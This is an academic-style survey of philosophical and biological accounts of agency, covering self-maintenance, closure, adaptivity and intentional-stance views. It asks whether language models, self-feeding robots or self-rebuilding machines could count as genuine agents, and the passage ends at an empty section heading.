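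### Regulation as well as survival

Self-production supplies only a crude norm, because an autopoietic system either continues or ends. A cell drifting towards poison and a cell drifting away from it are both still intact, so autopoiesis alone does not make one better off than the other. In 2005 Di Paolo proposed adaptivity to fill this gap. An adaptive system regulates its states and interactions according to whether they move it towards or away from the limits of its survival. For example, a bacterium is adaptive if it responds to falling sugar before it starves.

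Barandiaran and colleagues quote Di Paolo's division of an action into phases, in which the system senses a negative tendency, activates a mechanism against it, reverses the tendency and then switches the mechanism off. A thermostat in a cooling room goes through much the same sequence but lacks closure, so regulation that looks adaptive cannot exclude machines unless closure is also required.

*What is Agency?* (Virenque and Mossio, 2023) connects closure and adaptivity in a single account. A closed system still needs matter and energy from outside, so it must interact with its surroundings. The parts it uses to do so, such as a bacterium's motors or a rabbit's legs, are among the parts it maintains. Agency, on this account, consists of the capacities by which a closed system governs its relations with the environment, and those capacities help to maintain the organisation that makes them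 possible. A system that also changes how it interacts in response to disturbances is an adaptive agent.

Virenque and Mossio judge whose purpose an activity serves by whether it helps to maintain the thing that performs it. A rabbit's foraging helps to explain why the rabbit, including its legs, still exists. A robot's gripper exists because an engineer wanted something picked up, and picking things up does nothing to rebuild the gripper. Their examples of natural action also include a plant bending towards light and a white blood cell pursuing a bacterium. The blood cell is a difficult case because its hunting protects the body more than the cell itself. Virenque and Mossio acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that animals with minds commonly behave in ways that do not seem to serve survival at all.

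Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argue that in the simplest organisms, acting on the environment and constructing oneself are two aspects of one organisation, separate only in a theorist's description. Sensing and moving are metabolic because they work through the same kinds of material change as the cell's internal processes. As some groups of organisms grew larger and came to depend on moving about, they evolved a specialised system for perception and movement that works independently of metabolism from moment to moment, though metabolism still has to build and maintain it. A rabbit's nerves can change its course without changing its digestion, but they would soon stop working if digestion stopped.

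A typical robot has the specialised system but no metabolism to support it. Its sensors, controller and motors can be as quick as an animal's, but it does not use the energy from its battery to make new motors. Excluders can plausibly explain why robots seem so much like agents by pointing out that engineers have copied the part of an animal that is easiest to observe. But Moreno and Etxeberria do not conclude that artificial agency is impossible. They ask whether people could build an organisation similar to the natural one, and whether agency could rest on different organising principles. If evolution could loosen the link between acting and self-construction, a critic may reasonably ask how closely the two must be linked for agency.

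### Language models and the three conditions

Xabier Barandiaran, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, later applied the conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), he and Lola Almendros argue that a language model fails two of the conditions and partly fails the third.

On individuality, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model is neither the product of its own activity nor directly affected by it. Training fixes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and a conversation doesn't change them. The only trace of the conversation is its text, which the program feeds back into the model at each step. They compare this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They also find it hard to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the mathematical operations that transform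 the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

Barandiaran and Almendros reach a more mixed verdict on asymmetry. A bare model does nothing until a prompt arrives and sets it on a path to the next output. But each output becomes part of the next input, so the model partly shapes what it responds to next. Developers strengthen this effect by adding memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and exchanges with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions shift the source of the interaction towards the model.

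They find that the model has no norms of its own. A programmer chose the error measure that training reduces, and nothing the model does puts its existence at risk. They add that a model can often identify its mistakes when asked but does not do so otherwise. This supports the conclusion only weakly, because it concerns how well models of the time performed, and the same article describes newer models with built-in self-checking. On their view, a model that corrected itself unprompted would still be applying standards that came from its training, so their case depends on where the standards come from and on the model's lack of precariousness.

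Barandiaran and Almendros's judgment about individuality fits a bare model better than a language-model agent. Suppose the shop program keeps notes on which suppliers deliver late and consults them before each order. The program produces the notes and the notes change what it does next, so its activity affects the program as a whole, even though the model's parameters stay the same. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that this is not self-production, because the program doesn't have to keep running for its parts to last. If it stopped, its notes would stay on the disk unchanged.

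If language models are not agents, we need another way to describe them. Barandiaran and Almendros find the common label "stochastic parrot", for a system that strings words together by probability without regard to meaning, too dismissive. They distinguish operations, which a mechanism carries out and people interpret by their results, from actions, whose purpose comes from the agent performing them. When the distinction does not matter, they use the word "task" for something that could be either, such as a translation. They describe a language model as an automaton that performs tasks in language, or an "interlocutor automaton". They also call it a "library-that-talks", since it makes a vast body of human writing available in conversation. Its output has the structure of purposeful activity because the people who wrote its training text had purposes, and because later training keeps the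 output within limits that people accept.

They also think such systems change human agency without having any of their own. When a writer accepts a sentence the software suggested and regards it as what she meant to say, her intention has formed partly in the exchange. They call this "midtended" agency, a middle ground between forming an intention in one's head and using a passive tool such as a notebook.

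Barandiaran and Almendros exclude language models because they find no self-sustaining identity of any kind in them, not because the models lack a metabolism. They hold that a person is also an agent at the level of habits, which form a network that sustains itself through use and gives rise to norms beyond survival. A philosopher who struggles to write a sentence correctly is trying to meet one of these norms. Software that had a self-sustaining identity would need to be assessed afresh.

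### Activity that depends on activity

The 2009 definition requires processes that would stop without one another, a condition called precarious operational closure. Nave (2022) argues in *Every body’s gotta eat*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis in philosophy, that this condition is too weak to separate organisms from machines.

Nave's main example is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the grid at a steady 400 kilovolts. When supply exceeds demand, the centre lowers prices. When demand rises, it calls on reserves such as a hydroelectric station in Snowdonia, and it uses forecasts to prepare for changes in the weather. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it failed to balance the grid, it would stop working once its backup generators ran out. The centre and the flow of power therefore depend on each other. Nave notes that the water cycle is also a loop of mutually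 dependent processes, and few people now think that the weather has intentions.

In Nave's view, the control centre's existence does not depend on its activity. Its transistors and copper wires do not fall apart when the current stops, and it can carry on as before once power returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane, by contrast, last only while its metabolism keeps renewing them. She therefore replaces closure among processes with the closure of constraints that Montévil, Mossio and Moreno developed, which requires the system's structures, as well as its activity, to depend on what the system does.

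A language-model agent might pass a test that requires only interdependent processes. A short script calls the model, the model's reply triggers the next call, and each stops without the other. The agent clearly fails the stricter test, which requires a system to rebuild its own parts, because it rebuilds neither the processor it runs on nor the stored script.

The thesis is mainly a criticism of Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes living things as systems that keep themselves within the states they expect to be in. Nave objects that a pendulum also returns to a stable state after a push, so on this view either everything has goals or nothing does. López-Díaz and Gershenson object to similar theories in much the same way. Making the stabilising mechanism more complicated, with a larger control centre and better forecasts, would bring a system no closer to having a goal of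 its own.

Part of her contrast needs qualifying. Transistors do wear out, though slowly, and some living things can stop and start again. A bacterial spore can lie dormant for years with its metabolism almost stopped and then resume growth, so the ability to survive a pause cannot be what disqualifies the control centre. The more secure difference is that a germinating spore's own enzymes start rebuilding it, while the centre's broken circuit boards stay broken until an engineer replaces them.

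### Organisms and algorithms

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that the design of computers prevents software from making itself. He was disputing claims that language models were approaching general intelligence, and he saw no sign that they were. Those remarks describe the systems of 2023 and have only historical interest here, but his conceptual argument is about three differences between organisms and algorithms of any size.

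The first is autopoiesis, or self-production. An organism's basic goal is to go on making itself, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm works towards a target that a programmer or user supplied, even if it is as general as finding patterns in text. Jaeger argues that adding parameters or data will not change this, because what matters is whether the system's constraints produce one another. He accepts that a program can imitate self-producing dynamics, but denies that the imitation would be alive.

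Jaeger's sense of embodiment concerns the relation between code and machinery. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. Jaeger points out that a cell lacks this separation. Its DNA is sometimes compared to a program and the enzymes that read it to the machine, but the cell makes those enzymes by reading DNA. The DNA also doesn't contain everything needed to make a working protein, which must first fold into shape through physical forces in an interior that the whole cell regulates. Code and machinery therefore make each other in a cell, whereas a program doesn't change the processor it runs on. Putting the program in a robot adds sensors and motors, but somebody else has to supply those too.

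This is Jaeger's most useful contribution to the exclusion argument, because it explains why running a program does not normally rebuild anything. It does not show that software could never be part of a closed system. A conventional program might control a factory that made and installed new processors for it. The program would still be separate from its hardware in the engineer's sense, but it would be renewing the processors it ran on. Jaeger says that an artificial agent would have to generate its own hardware, according to its own goals, and he thinks this would also take a new kind of computing and far more adaptable materials.

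Jaeger's last difference uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, all the variables and rules are already defined. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism has to work out which problems matter before it can solve any. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because searching for what is relevant requires a defined set of possibilities, and defining that set already requires a judgement of relevance.

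If Jaeger's point about large worlds is about what programs can do, it is hard to reconcile with what Barandiaran and Almendros report. Jaeger says that double meanings have no place in a purely formal system, but Barandiaran and Almendros cite research in which language models explained jokes, though with notable limitations. They also describe the models as working within the flexible, context-dependent use of ordinary language. Their report does not refute the point if it is about whether anything matters to a program, since a program might pick out what is relevant to a customer without anything being relevant to the program itself. But Jaeger's reason for thinking that nothing is relevant to a program is that it is not autopoietic, so the point about large worlds adds little to the first difference.

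### History and material

The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) take the most restrictive view. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, a reply to Ali Hossaini's question about agency in AI, they hold that only cells can show minimal agency. They exclude viruses, which copy themselves only by using a host cell, and ecosystems, which contain agents without being agents. They think machines are unlikely to develop agency, and when a machine seems to have some, they attribute it to the machine's makers.

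Soto and Sonnenschein give some of the same reasons as the other accounts. An AI system does not maintain or reproduce itself, and its designers make its hardware. They also ask who would judge whether its actions had succeeded. If its creator is the judge, the standard comes from outside the system. Their two further reasons do not depend on how the system is organised and would apply even to a machine that repaired itself.

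One difference between a flame and an organism is history. A flame can start wherever the conditions are right, but every organism alive today descends from earlier organisms. Descent is a doubtful requirement for agency, though, because the first cells had no parent cells. If they swam towards food and rebuilt themselves from it, it would be strange to deny that they were agents and then grant agency to their identical descendants.

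Another argument concerns material. A hammer can be steel or stone as long as it drives the nail, but Soto and Sonnenschein argue that what an organism does is inseparable from the particular molecules that make it up. They infer that agency is probably inseparable from that material too. Known organisms do depend on the detailed properties of their proteins and membranes, which makes their organisation hard to copy in silicon, but this does not show that no other material could support the same kind of organisation.

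### How far the exclusion reaches

All these authors would deny that the shop program is an agent as it runs today. They disagree about what would have to change.

| Authors | What they exclude | Main ground | What could still qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Present language models, with or without agent extensions | No self-sustaining identity and no norms of their own | Any network of processes that sustains itself and regulates its interactions, living or not |
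| Jaeger | All algorithms on digital computers, including those in robots | Goals come from outside, and software does not make its hardware | A system that makes its own hardware for its own goals |
| Nave | Machines whose parts last without the machine's activity | No closure of constraints | A system whose parts depend on its own activity |
| Virenque and Mossio | Artefacts that exist to serve someone else's purposes | No closure of constraints | A closed system that governs its dealings with its environment |
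| Soto and Sonnenschein | Probably all machines | No self-maintenance, no line of descent and the wrong material | Cells |

Only the first row clearly allows software alone to qualify as an agent. Jaeger and Nave set conditions that a program could meet only together with a body it helped to build, and both expect to find those conditions in living things. Jaeger predicts that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. No engineer can give a new machine an ancestry, so better engineering might never satisfy the conditions in the last row.

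Those who exclude software from agency would disagree about a cell that a chemist assembled from chemicals. If it fed, repaired its membrane and swam away from poison, it would satisfy the organisational accounts despite being artificial. It would meet Soto and Sonnenschein's requirement for the right material, but not their requirement that an agent come from a parent. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, allows for such a case by distinguishing the simplest agent in nature from the simplest agent that could exist, including a synthetic one. He calls the search for the second more radical because it means working out which organisation and materials agency requires, regardless of which ones organisms use.

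## The case that some machines could meet the criterion

Several theorists who deny that present-day software has genuine agency would accept a machine that maintained itself as an agent. Engineers have already built robots that find their own energy and robots that replace their own parts, though none of these rebuilds itself as a bacterium does. Some theorists also think that an agent could maintain a pattern of behaviour instead of a body.

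### Three senses of metabolism

In the 1990s, researchers in artificial life, a field that builds and simulates lifelike systems, disagreed about whether a creature that existed only in a computer could literally be alive. Boden (1998) argued in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* that the answer depends on which of three things people mean by metabolism.

The weakest sense of metabolism is energy dependence, which means that a thing exists and persists as a material unit only while it has energy. Virtual creatures pass this test because they vanish when someone unplugs the computer. But the test is too easy, because an active volcano also passes it. Boden says that such a volcano would not exist without its energy but does not metabolise.

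A stronger sense of metabolism requires an individual energy store. The system receives or collects a limited amount of energy, uses it to behave, and dies when it can get no more. This sense takes the body's existence for granted. Some robots qualify, but virtual creatures do not, because their energy levels are only numbers. Boden's main example is the norn, a creature in the computer game *Creatures* with a simulated biochemistry of 255 chemicals and a brain that starts with 1,000 artificial neurons. A norn can be hungry in the game, but it contains no glucose, and its supply of electricity does not depend on whether it eats.

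The strongest sense of metabolism is bodily maintenance, in which a system uses and budgets energy to build and repair its own body. Boden holds that this requires closely interlocking biochemical processes, because an organism has to synthesise the molecules that compose it, store energy so that it doesn't die whenever the supply fails, and convert the stored energy into a form that can drive many different processes. Bodily maintenance excludes virtual creatures and every robot that engineers envisaged in 1998. It would admit an artefact that really metabolised, even if its biochemistry were exotic and perhaps not based on carbon.

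Boden's concept of bodily maintenance is close to metabolic closure, but they differ in two ways. Closure of constraints is not defined in terms of biochemistry, so it might apply to a machine that rebuilt itself by other means. It also requires the parts to maintain one another in a circle, which Boden implies but does not define.

Boden's argument is about life, so it implies that robots are not agents only if we add the premise that only living things are agents, which she does not supply. She says that robots whose designs evolved over thousands of generations are autonomous in a significant sense, although they have no metabolism. She also rejects Maturana and Varela's claim that every living thing is a cognitive system, so she does not assume that life and mind always go together. Even if a robot with its own energy store were alive, inferring from this that it is an agent would require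 the premise that being alive in that modest sense is enough for agency.

Her reason for keeping metabolism in the definition of life is also open to question. She argues that advances in biochemistry confirm its importance, and that the only reason to drop it is the assumption that life is an abstract organisation, which is the point in dispute. But biochemistry describes organisms on Earth, so it is weaker evidence about what every possible living thing must do.

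### Robots that feed themselves

Around 1950, W. Grey Walter built two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he described as tortoises. Boden reports that they moved around the floor and periodically stopped to recharge their batteries. She accepts that such robots would count as alive if metabolism meant only having an individual energy store. A tortoise that failed to recharge stopped moving but, like Nave's control centre, could carry on as before once it had power again.

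A group of engineers in Bristol later built robots that got their energy from food. These EcoBots ran on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and release electrons that an electrode collects. *Microbial fuel cells*, a review of the technology, describes EcoBot-I as the first robot to run directly on such cells without batteries or solar panels. Its bacteria fed on glucose and slowly charged a set of capacitors. Once full, the capacitors powered the motors, and the robot moved towards a light.

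EcoBot-II could use less refined food. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues tried sugar, fruit and dead flies in bench experiments with the fuel cells. In endurance tests, the robot ran for 12 days while it moved towards light, measured the temperature and transmitted a reading about every 14 minutes. In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues claimed only partial energetic autonomy for the robot, which people still had to feed.

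In *EcoBot-III*, Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues addressed this limitation with an artificial digestive system and a design that let the robot collect food and water from its surroundings. A news report, *Self-sustaining robot has an artificial gut* (2010), describes the robot eating partly processed sewage, excreting the remains and operating without help for several days. *Artificial gut frees sewage-eating robot from humans* gives its average speed as only about 21 centimetres a day and reports that Melhuish expected it to use much of the energy from a diet of flies to digest them.

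The EcoBots clearly meet Boden's energy-store condition, and EcoBot-III even had to divide its energy between moving and digesting. But none of its electricity went into making or repairing a motor, so it did not maintain its body. The bacteria complicate this verdict because they did maintain themselves, using food brought by the robot's machinery, which ran on the electricity they released. The robot therefore helped to keep the bacteria alive, but the bacteria only powered its pumps and motors and did not repair them. By Montévil and Mossio's definition, the robot and its bacteria were not a closed system.

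Most work on robots with needs has dealt only with energy. The review *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* found few studies that gave robots other physiological needs, such as keeping an engine intact or at a suitable temperature. Keeping a battery charged is easier than maintaining a whole robot, so a robot that recharges itself is weak evidence that engineers are close to building one that maintains itself.

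### Robots that add parts to themselves

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, worked on the body instead of the energy supply. They complain that the bodies of ordinary robots are closed systems, by which they mean that no material enters or leaves, not that the parts maintain one another. They count a robot's physical growth as "robot metabolism" if it meets two conditions:

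1. The robot grows by its own abilities, without active physical help from anything except other robots made of the same components.
2. It takes in only energy and material, and the material consists of robots or robot parts.

Their basic part is the Truss Link, a battery-powered bar that weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnet at each end turns freely, so links can join at a wide range of angles. One link on its own can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, seven links went through a series of changes on a course 3.9 metres long:

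1. Three links joined to form a triangle, and three others formed a three-pointed star.
2. The triangle attached itself to the star, which produced a diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
4. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

The walking stick made the robot about two-thirds faster down a 10-degree slope. The robot covered less ground with each step, about 0.20 body lengths compared with 0.27, but it took a step every 16 seconds instead of every 36. In another demonstration, a robot of this final shape dropped a dead link and replaced it with one it found.

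A person controlled all the physical robots from a keyboard, either by sending commands to particular links or by starting scripts that ran without feedback. The researchers had also used simulations to find a course on which the folding would work. Their first condition therefore rules out outside machinery, such as a crane, but allows a human operator. The experiments show that a body can grow and replace parts without such machinery, but they do not show a robot deciding when or how to do so.

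These robots come closer to bodily maintenance than the EcoBots do, but they fall short of it. Wyder and colleagues compare their small set of standard parts to the roughly 20 amino acids from which organisms build proteins. However, a loose Truss Link already has its own motor and can crawl, whereas an amino acid cannot do the work of an enzyme. A cell makes constraints out of material that did not previously work as constraints, while the robot collects and arranges links that already work as constraints and whose motors all come from a workshop. The robot does maintain the arrangement, which matters because a tetrahedron can move in ways that a pile of links cannot.

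### A factory that rebuilds itself

An imaginary factory could go further. It digs up sand and metal ores, smelts them and uses the products to make solar panels, tools, processors and repair robots. When these wear out, the factory makes replacements, so it needs no spare parts or electricity from outside.

This factory would satisfy Montévil and Mossio's definition. Each machine depends on others that make or repair it, and other machines depend on it in turn. The set does not split into two closed sets, because the smelters and the robots would soon fail without each other. The sun and the ground would remain external to the factory, as the water of the pond is to the bacterium. The factory would be precarious too, even if it took decades to fall apart.

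Making processors would probably be the hardest part. If the factory bought its processors but made everything else, the remaining machines could still form a closed set, since Montévil and Mossio allow a closed system to depend on external constraints. But that set would exclude the processors, which run the control program.

Even the complete factory would support only the claim that a machine could have genuine agency, not the narrower claim that a program could. The self-maintaining system would be the whole factory, and the control program would be one of its parts. The program would no more be a separate agent than a rabbit's nervous system is a separate animal.

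The factory's purpose is also open to dispute, since its builders might have wanted it to make cars. Making cars would serve the owners, but the car production line would lie outside the closed set because it would not help maintain the other machines. Digging ore to repair the smelters would serve the factory as well. Virenque and Mossio's test is whether an activity helps to maintain whatever performs it, so digging ore would pass and making cars would fail. Breeders have similarly increased cows' milk yield for their own purposes, but this does not show that cows graze on the breeders' behalf.

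Boden would probably still deny that the factory was alive. She cites Eric Drexler's argument that even an alien biochemistry would have to work through molecules that diffuse freely and fit together by shape. Factories instead depend on conveyor belts and exact positioning. Closure of constraints does not depend on how the parts are assembled, so someone who insists on biochemistry has to explain why this should affect whether a system acts for itself.

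The factory has an enormous number of parts, whereas Moreno is looking for the simplest possible agent. Moreno argues that studying how biology generated agents is ultimately necessary, because it teaches lessons that builders of synthetic systems will need. Building such systems may still seem the better way to find the simplest agent, since a builder can leave out whatever evolution happened to include.

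Soto and Sonnenschein quote Moreno's description of an autonomous system as one that actively maintains its identity, and they add that a minimal agent must also change its environment to its own benefit. Ashkenasy's nine peptides do nothing to their surroundings, so they would fail this condition. The factory would meet it every time it dug up ore to repair itself.

The table shows how these systems fare under Boden's three senses. The first column uses a generous reading, so a robot passes if its activity stops without energy.

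| System | Depends on energy | Has its own energy store | Builds and maintains its body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norn in *Creatures* | Yes | No, it only simulates one | No |
| Grey Walter's tortoise | Yes | Yes, a battery it recharges | No |
| EcoBot-III | Yes | Yes, from food it collects | No, apart from its bacteria |
| Truss Link robot | Yes | Yes, a battery in each link | Partly, from ready-made links |
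| Imaginary factory | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless this requires biochemistry |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Keeping a habit going

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, acknowledge that designing artificial agents that physically make themselves has proved difficult. They describe an alternative that they credit to Di Paolo (2003), citing Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) among those who developed it. The robot keeps an ordinary manufactured body, and its designers aim for sensorimotor autonomy, a self-sustaining pattern of perception and action, such as a habit, that persists only while the robot exercises it. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that such a pattern could be a source of norms and goals for a machine, much as metabolism is for an organism.

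An invented model shows how a habit might sustain itself. A wheeled robot has a link between seeing a lamp and turning towards it. The link has a strength, s, which starts at 1, and the robot goes through the same steps every minute:

1. It checks whether the lamp is in view.
2. If the lamp is in view and s is above 0.5, the robot turns towards the lamp, which helps to keep it in view.
3. The link loses a tenth of its strength.
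4. If the robot turned towards the lamp, the link gains 0.1.

The new strength is therefore:

s(new) = 0.9 × s(old) + 0.1 × a

Here a is 1 if the robot turned towards the lamp during that minute and 0 if it did not. While the lamp stays in view, the gain balances the loss and s remains at 1. If somebody covers the lamp, the link starts to fade. If the lamp reappears after six minutes, the link's strength is about 0.53, so the robot turns towards the lamp and the link begins to recover. If it reappears after seven minutes, the strength is about 0.48, so the robot sees the lamp but does not turn, and the link continues to fade even though the lamp is shining.

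The habit of turning towards the lamp survives under this rule because it helps keep the lamp in view, which exercises the link. A habit of turning away would not last, because each turn would put the lamp out of sight and deprive the link of exercise. The robot could become adaptive in Di Paolo's sense if it began to search for the lamp whenever the link's strength fell below 0.7. It would then start searching after four minutes of darkness and have three minutes to find the lamp before the habit was lost.

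Critics can object that the robot seems to have nothing to lose, because its body survives when the habit ends. Its motors still work, and it could acquire another habit the next day, whereas a bacterium dies when its metabolism fails.

A defender can reply that this objection concerns the wrong individual. On this view, the habit or a whole network of habits has to maintain itself, and that does end. The defender can also cite Barandiaran and Almendros's example of a philosopher struggling to write a sentence correctly, which involves a norm beyond survival. But the philosopher also has a living body, so the example does not show that habits could give rise to norms in a body that does not maintain itself.

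In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) observes that theorists of sensorimotor autonomy usually assume the systems they discuss are autopoietic. She argues that a person combined with a device, or an organised group of people, can satisfy Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency without being alive as a whole. Tomczyk suggests that an artificial system could one day have the same kind of agency through non-biological processes, but her examples cannot test this, since they meet the conditions only because they contain living people.

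Another weakness of the invented model is that the programmer supplied the habit's precariousness. The link fades because a line of code reduces a number every minute, so switching the robot off overnight would preserve the habit. A robot whose links were made of a material that lost its conductivity unless current flowed through it would be a stronger case, because its habits would fade for physical reasons, whether or not any program was running.

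Kiverstein and colleagues hope to describe sensorimotor autonomy mathematically with the free energy principle, despite objections like Nave's. They concede that the principle applies to pendulums. But a pendulum cannot actively change its relation to its surroundings, so they distinguish it from systems that choose actions based on the consequences they expect, such as a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food. Miguel Aguilera and others object that the mathematics assumes a symmetrical interaction between a system and its environment, whereas agency requires an asymmetrical one. Kiverstein and colleagues consider the matter unsettled, and in 2022 they knew of nobody who had built the formal models they had in mind.

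### Agency by degrees

The exclusion argument treats agency as something a system either has or lacks, whereas Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, treat it as a matter of degree along eight dimensions. They start by asking whether an organism as a whole can cause anything. A sceptic might attribute what the organism does to its environment, to one of its parts, or to its smallest particles. Potter and Mitchell choose their eight conditions to answer these three doubts together.

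All their examples are organisms, but they say explicitly that other systems might qualify. The right-hand column of this table applies their conditions to the shop program.

| Condition | What it requires | The shop program |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A physical boundary, and a state out of equilibrium with the surroundings | The running server has both, as does an electric oven |
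| Persistence | Lasting long enough to have effects | It lasts, but without rebuilding its parts |
| Endogenous activity | Starting some activity from within | Its loop prompts the next step once someone has started it |
| Holistic integration | Parts that make sense only within the whole | Limited, since an operator can swap the model or edit the notes |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Small-scale physics that does not fix the next state | Present in all matter, though digital circuits suppress its effects |
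| Multiple realisability | Patterns whose effects do not depend on fine physical detail | High, since the same code runs on different machines |
| Historicity | A structure shaped by past success and failure | Training shaped the model, by standards that developers chose |
| Agent-level normativity | Events that are good or bad for the system as a whole | In dispute |

Thermodynamic autonomy is a much less demanding requirement than metabolic closure. Potter and Mitchell treat self-maintenance under persistence, where they contrast organisms with rocks, which persist because they are hard and chemically inert. A stored program persists more like a rock than like an organism.

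The argument against reducing an agent to its particles relies heavily on multiple realisability. Potter and Mitchell point out that a typical neuron fires if it receives enough signals within a short period, often regardless of each signal's exact timing, so many different arrangements of signals have the same effect. If the outcome depends on the overall pattern but not on the fine detail, the pattern is the better candidate for the cause. Computer memory is similar, since small variations in voltage do not change whether a cell stores a 0 or a 1. This part of their account may fit software better than it fits organisms.

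The case for the program is weaker on historicity and normativity. Natural selection favoured bacteria that swam towards food because this helped them persist, and Potter and Mitchell hold that food therefore acquired a meaning for the whole bacterium. They allow, in general terms, for other criteria of selection. Training might then give a model's internal states a meaning too, but that meaning would reflect what developers rewarded. Defenders of closure would answer that standards set by developers are not intrinsic norms.

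Whether a machine can have agency under the eight dimensions depends on how they combine. If strength on one can compensate for weakness on another, the shop program has some agency despite never rebuilding itself. If a score of zero on any dimension rules out agency, the graded account can exclude a system as firmly as the closure criterion does. Potter and Mitchell call each condition necessary but also expect systems to do well on some and poorly on others. They do not specify how much persistence an agent needs or require that it come from self-repair, so lack of metabolic closure alone would not give the program a zero.

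López-Díaz and Gershenson keep self-maintenance much nearer the centre. They distinguish four conditions that other authors often run together:

- Autonomy is the regeneration of a system's own constraints while matter flows through it.
- Goal-directedness is maintenance that favours the system's continued viability.
- Agency is the system's own regulation of its dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen.
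- Open-endedness is the capacity to rebuild the variables, instruments and norms that define what will count as viable in future.

López-Díaz and Gershenson derive weaker kinds of organisation by deleting relations from a diagram of a complete self-constructing system. One organisation ranks below another if it keeps only some of the other's relations, so two organisations that each have a relation the other lacks cannot be ranked against each other. The result is a partial order, which they distinguish from an evolutionary ladder. Under this ordering, a machine could resemble an organism in one respect without ranking just below it.

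Time is central to López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory because constraints act, decay and get rebuilt at different speeds. A diagram of which parts produce which others leaves this out. They argue that once the processes unfold over time, a closed organisation can guide what it does now by what it will need later. The shop program also anticipates future needs, for example when it orders extra stock before Christmas. But it does not regenerate its own constraints, so it would show anticipation without autonomy. On the biological route to agency that they defend, anticipation builds on a system that already maintains itself.

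They do not conclude that machines are excluded in principle. They treat whether a part's function comes from its contribution to the whole as one diagnostic dimension among several, which cannot by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. They also want evidence from interventions, because a diagram of closure does not prove that a physical system has closure. For the Truss Link robots, a suitable experiment would be to disable a link and see whether the robot replaced it without a human operator. For the imaginary factory, it would be to remove a machine that makes other machines and see whether the factory could build a replacement.

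## The case that agency does not need self-maintenance

Many philosophers and AI researchers define agency without reference to self-repair. They look at what causes a system's behaviour, how an observer can best predict that behaviour, or how it would change if the system's actions had different results. For example, someone playing chess against a computer does well to assume that the program is trying to win, whether or not it can repair its own processor. If one of these definitions captures genuine agency, the exclusion argument's premise that agency requires self-maintenance is false.

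### Beliefs, desires and reasons

The standard theory in philosophy defines agency as the capacity to act intentionally. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) explains that philosophers often link intention to mental states that cause behaviour. A cliff diver jumps because she wants to reach the water and believes that jumping will get her there. Someone who slips off the cliff may have the same desire and belief, but these do not cause the fall. Metabolism keeps both people alive, but it does not help explain why only one of them acted.

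Whether a machine is an agent then depends on what counts as a belief. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* adopts the philosophers Newen and Starzak's conditions. A belief must be able to combine with other information and with different motives, have some internal structure, and change in response to new evidence. A thermostat's metal strip doesn't meet these conditions because it can only switch the boiler on or off, whereas a person who believes that the room is cold can shut the window, put on a jumper or warn a guest.

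A chat model, which answers a user's messages with text, is a harder case. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) applies functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or desire because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. She cites research that found states inside language models that correspond to concepts such as honesty and risk, and that traced how such states affect what the models write. She thinks this makes a strong case that the models think, but that whether they have aims and desires is a more complex question. The standard theory requires desires as well as beliefs.

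In the shop program, an instruction to make a profit combines with information about suppliers to produce orders. The instruction therefore has something like the causal role of a desire, although those who deny that artificial agents have genuine agency will say that the desire belongs to whoever wrote the instruction.

Some versions of the theory have stricter requirements. Dung suggests that acting for reasons may require the ability to reflect on them and endorse or reject them. Such standards can exclude most animals as well as machines, which is why van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, reject definitions that model all agency on human agency.

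### Predicting behaviour from goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that does not require looking inside the system. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative, the physical stance, means predicting its behaviour from the laws of physics and its physical make-up. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare the two stances in *Agents and Devices*, using examples from Dennett's work.

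Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. Orseau and colleagues mention an opposite case, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that can choose moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat is a borderline case because "keep the room near the chosen temperature" is about as simple as "if the room is too cold, start heating".

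Readers of Dennett disagree about what it shows when the intentional stance successfully predicts a system's behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) interprets him as denying that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. On Dung's interpretation, goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour that an observer can discern by taking that stance. Only Dung's interpretation allows genuine agency to be something a system has in its own right.

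On either interpretation, the stance applies easily to language models. Dung thinks the best way to predict what a sufficiently complex basic language model will do is to treat it as having the goal of predicting text accurately. The shop program's owner can predict many of the prices it sets by assuming that it wants to make money.

### Scoring a goal against a mechanism

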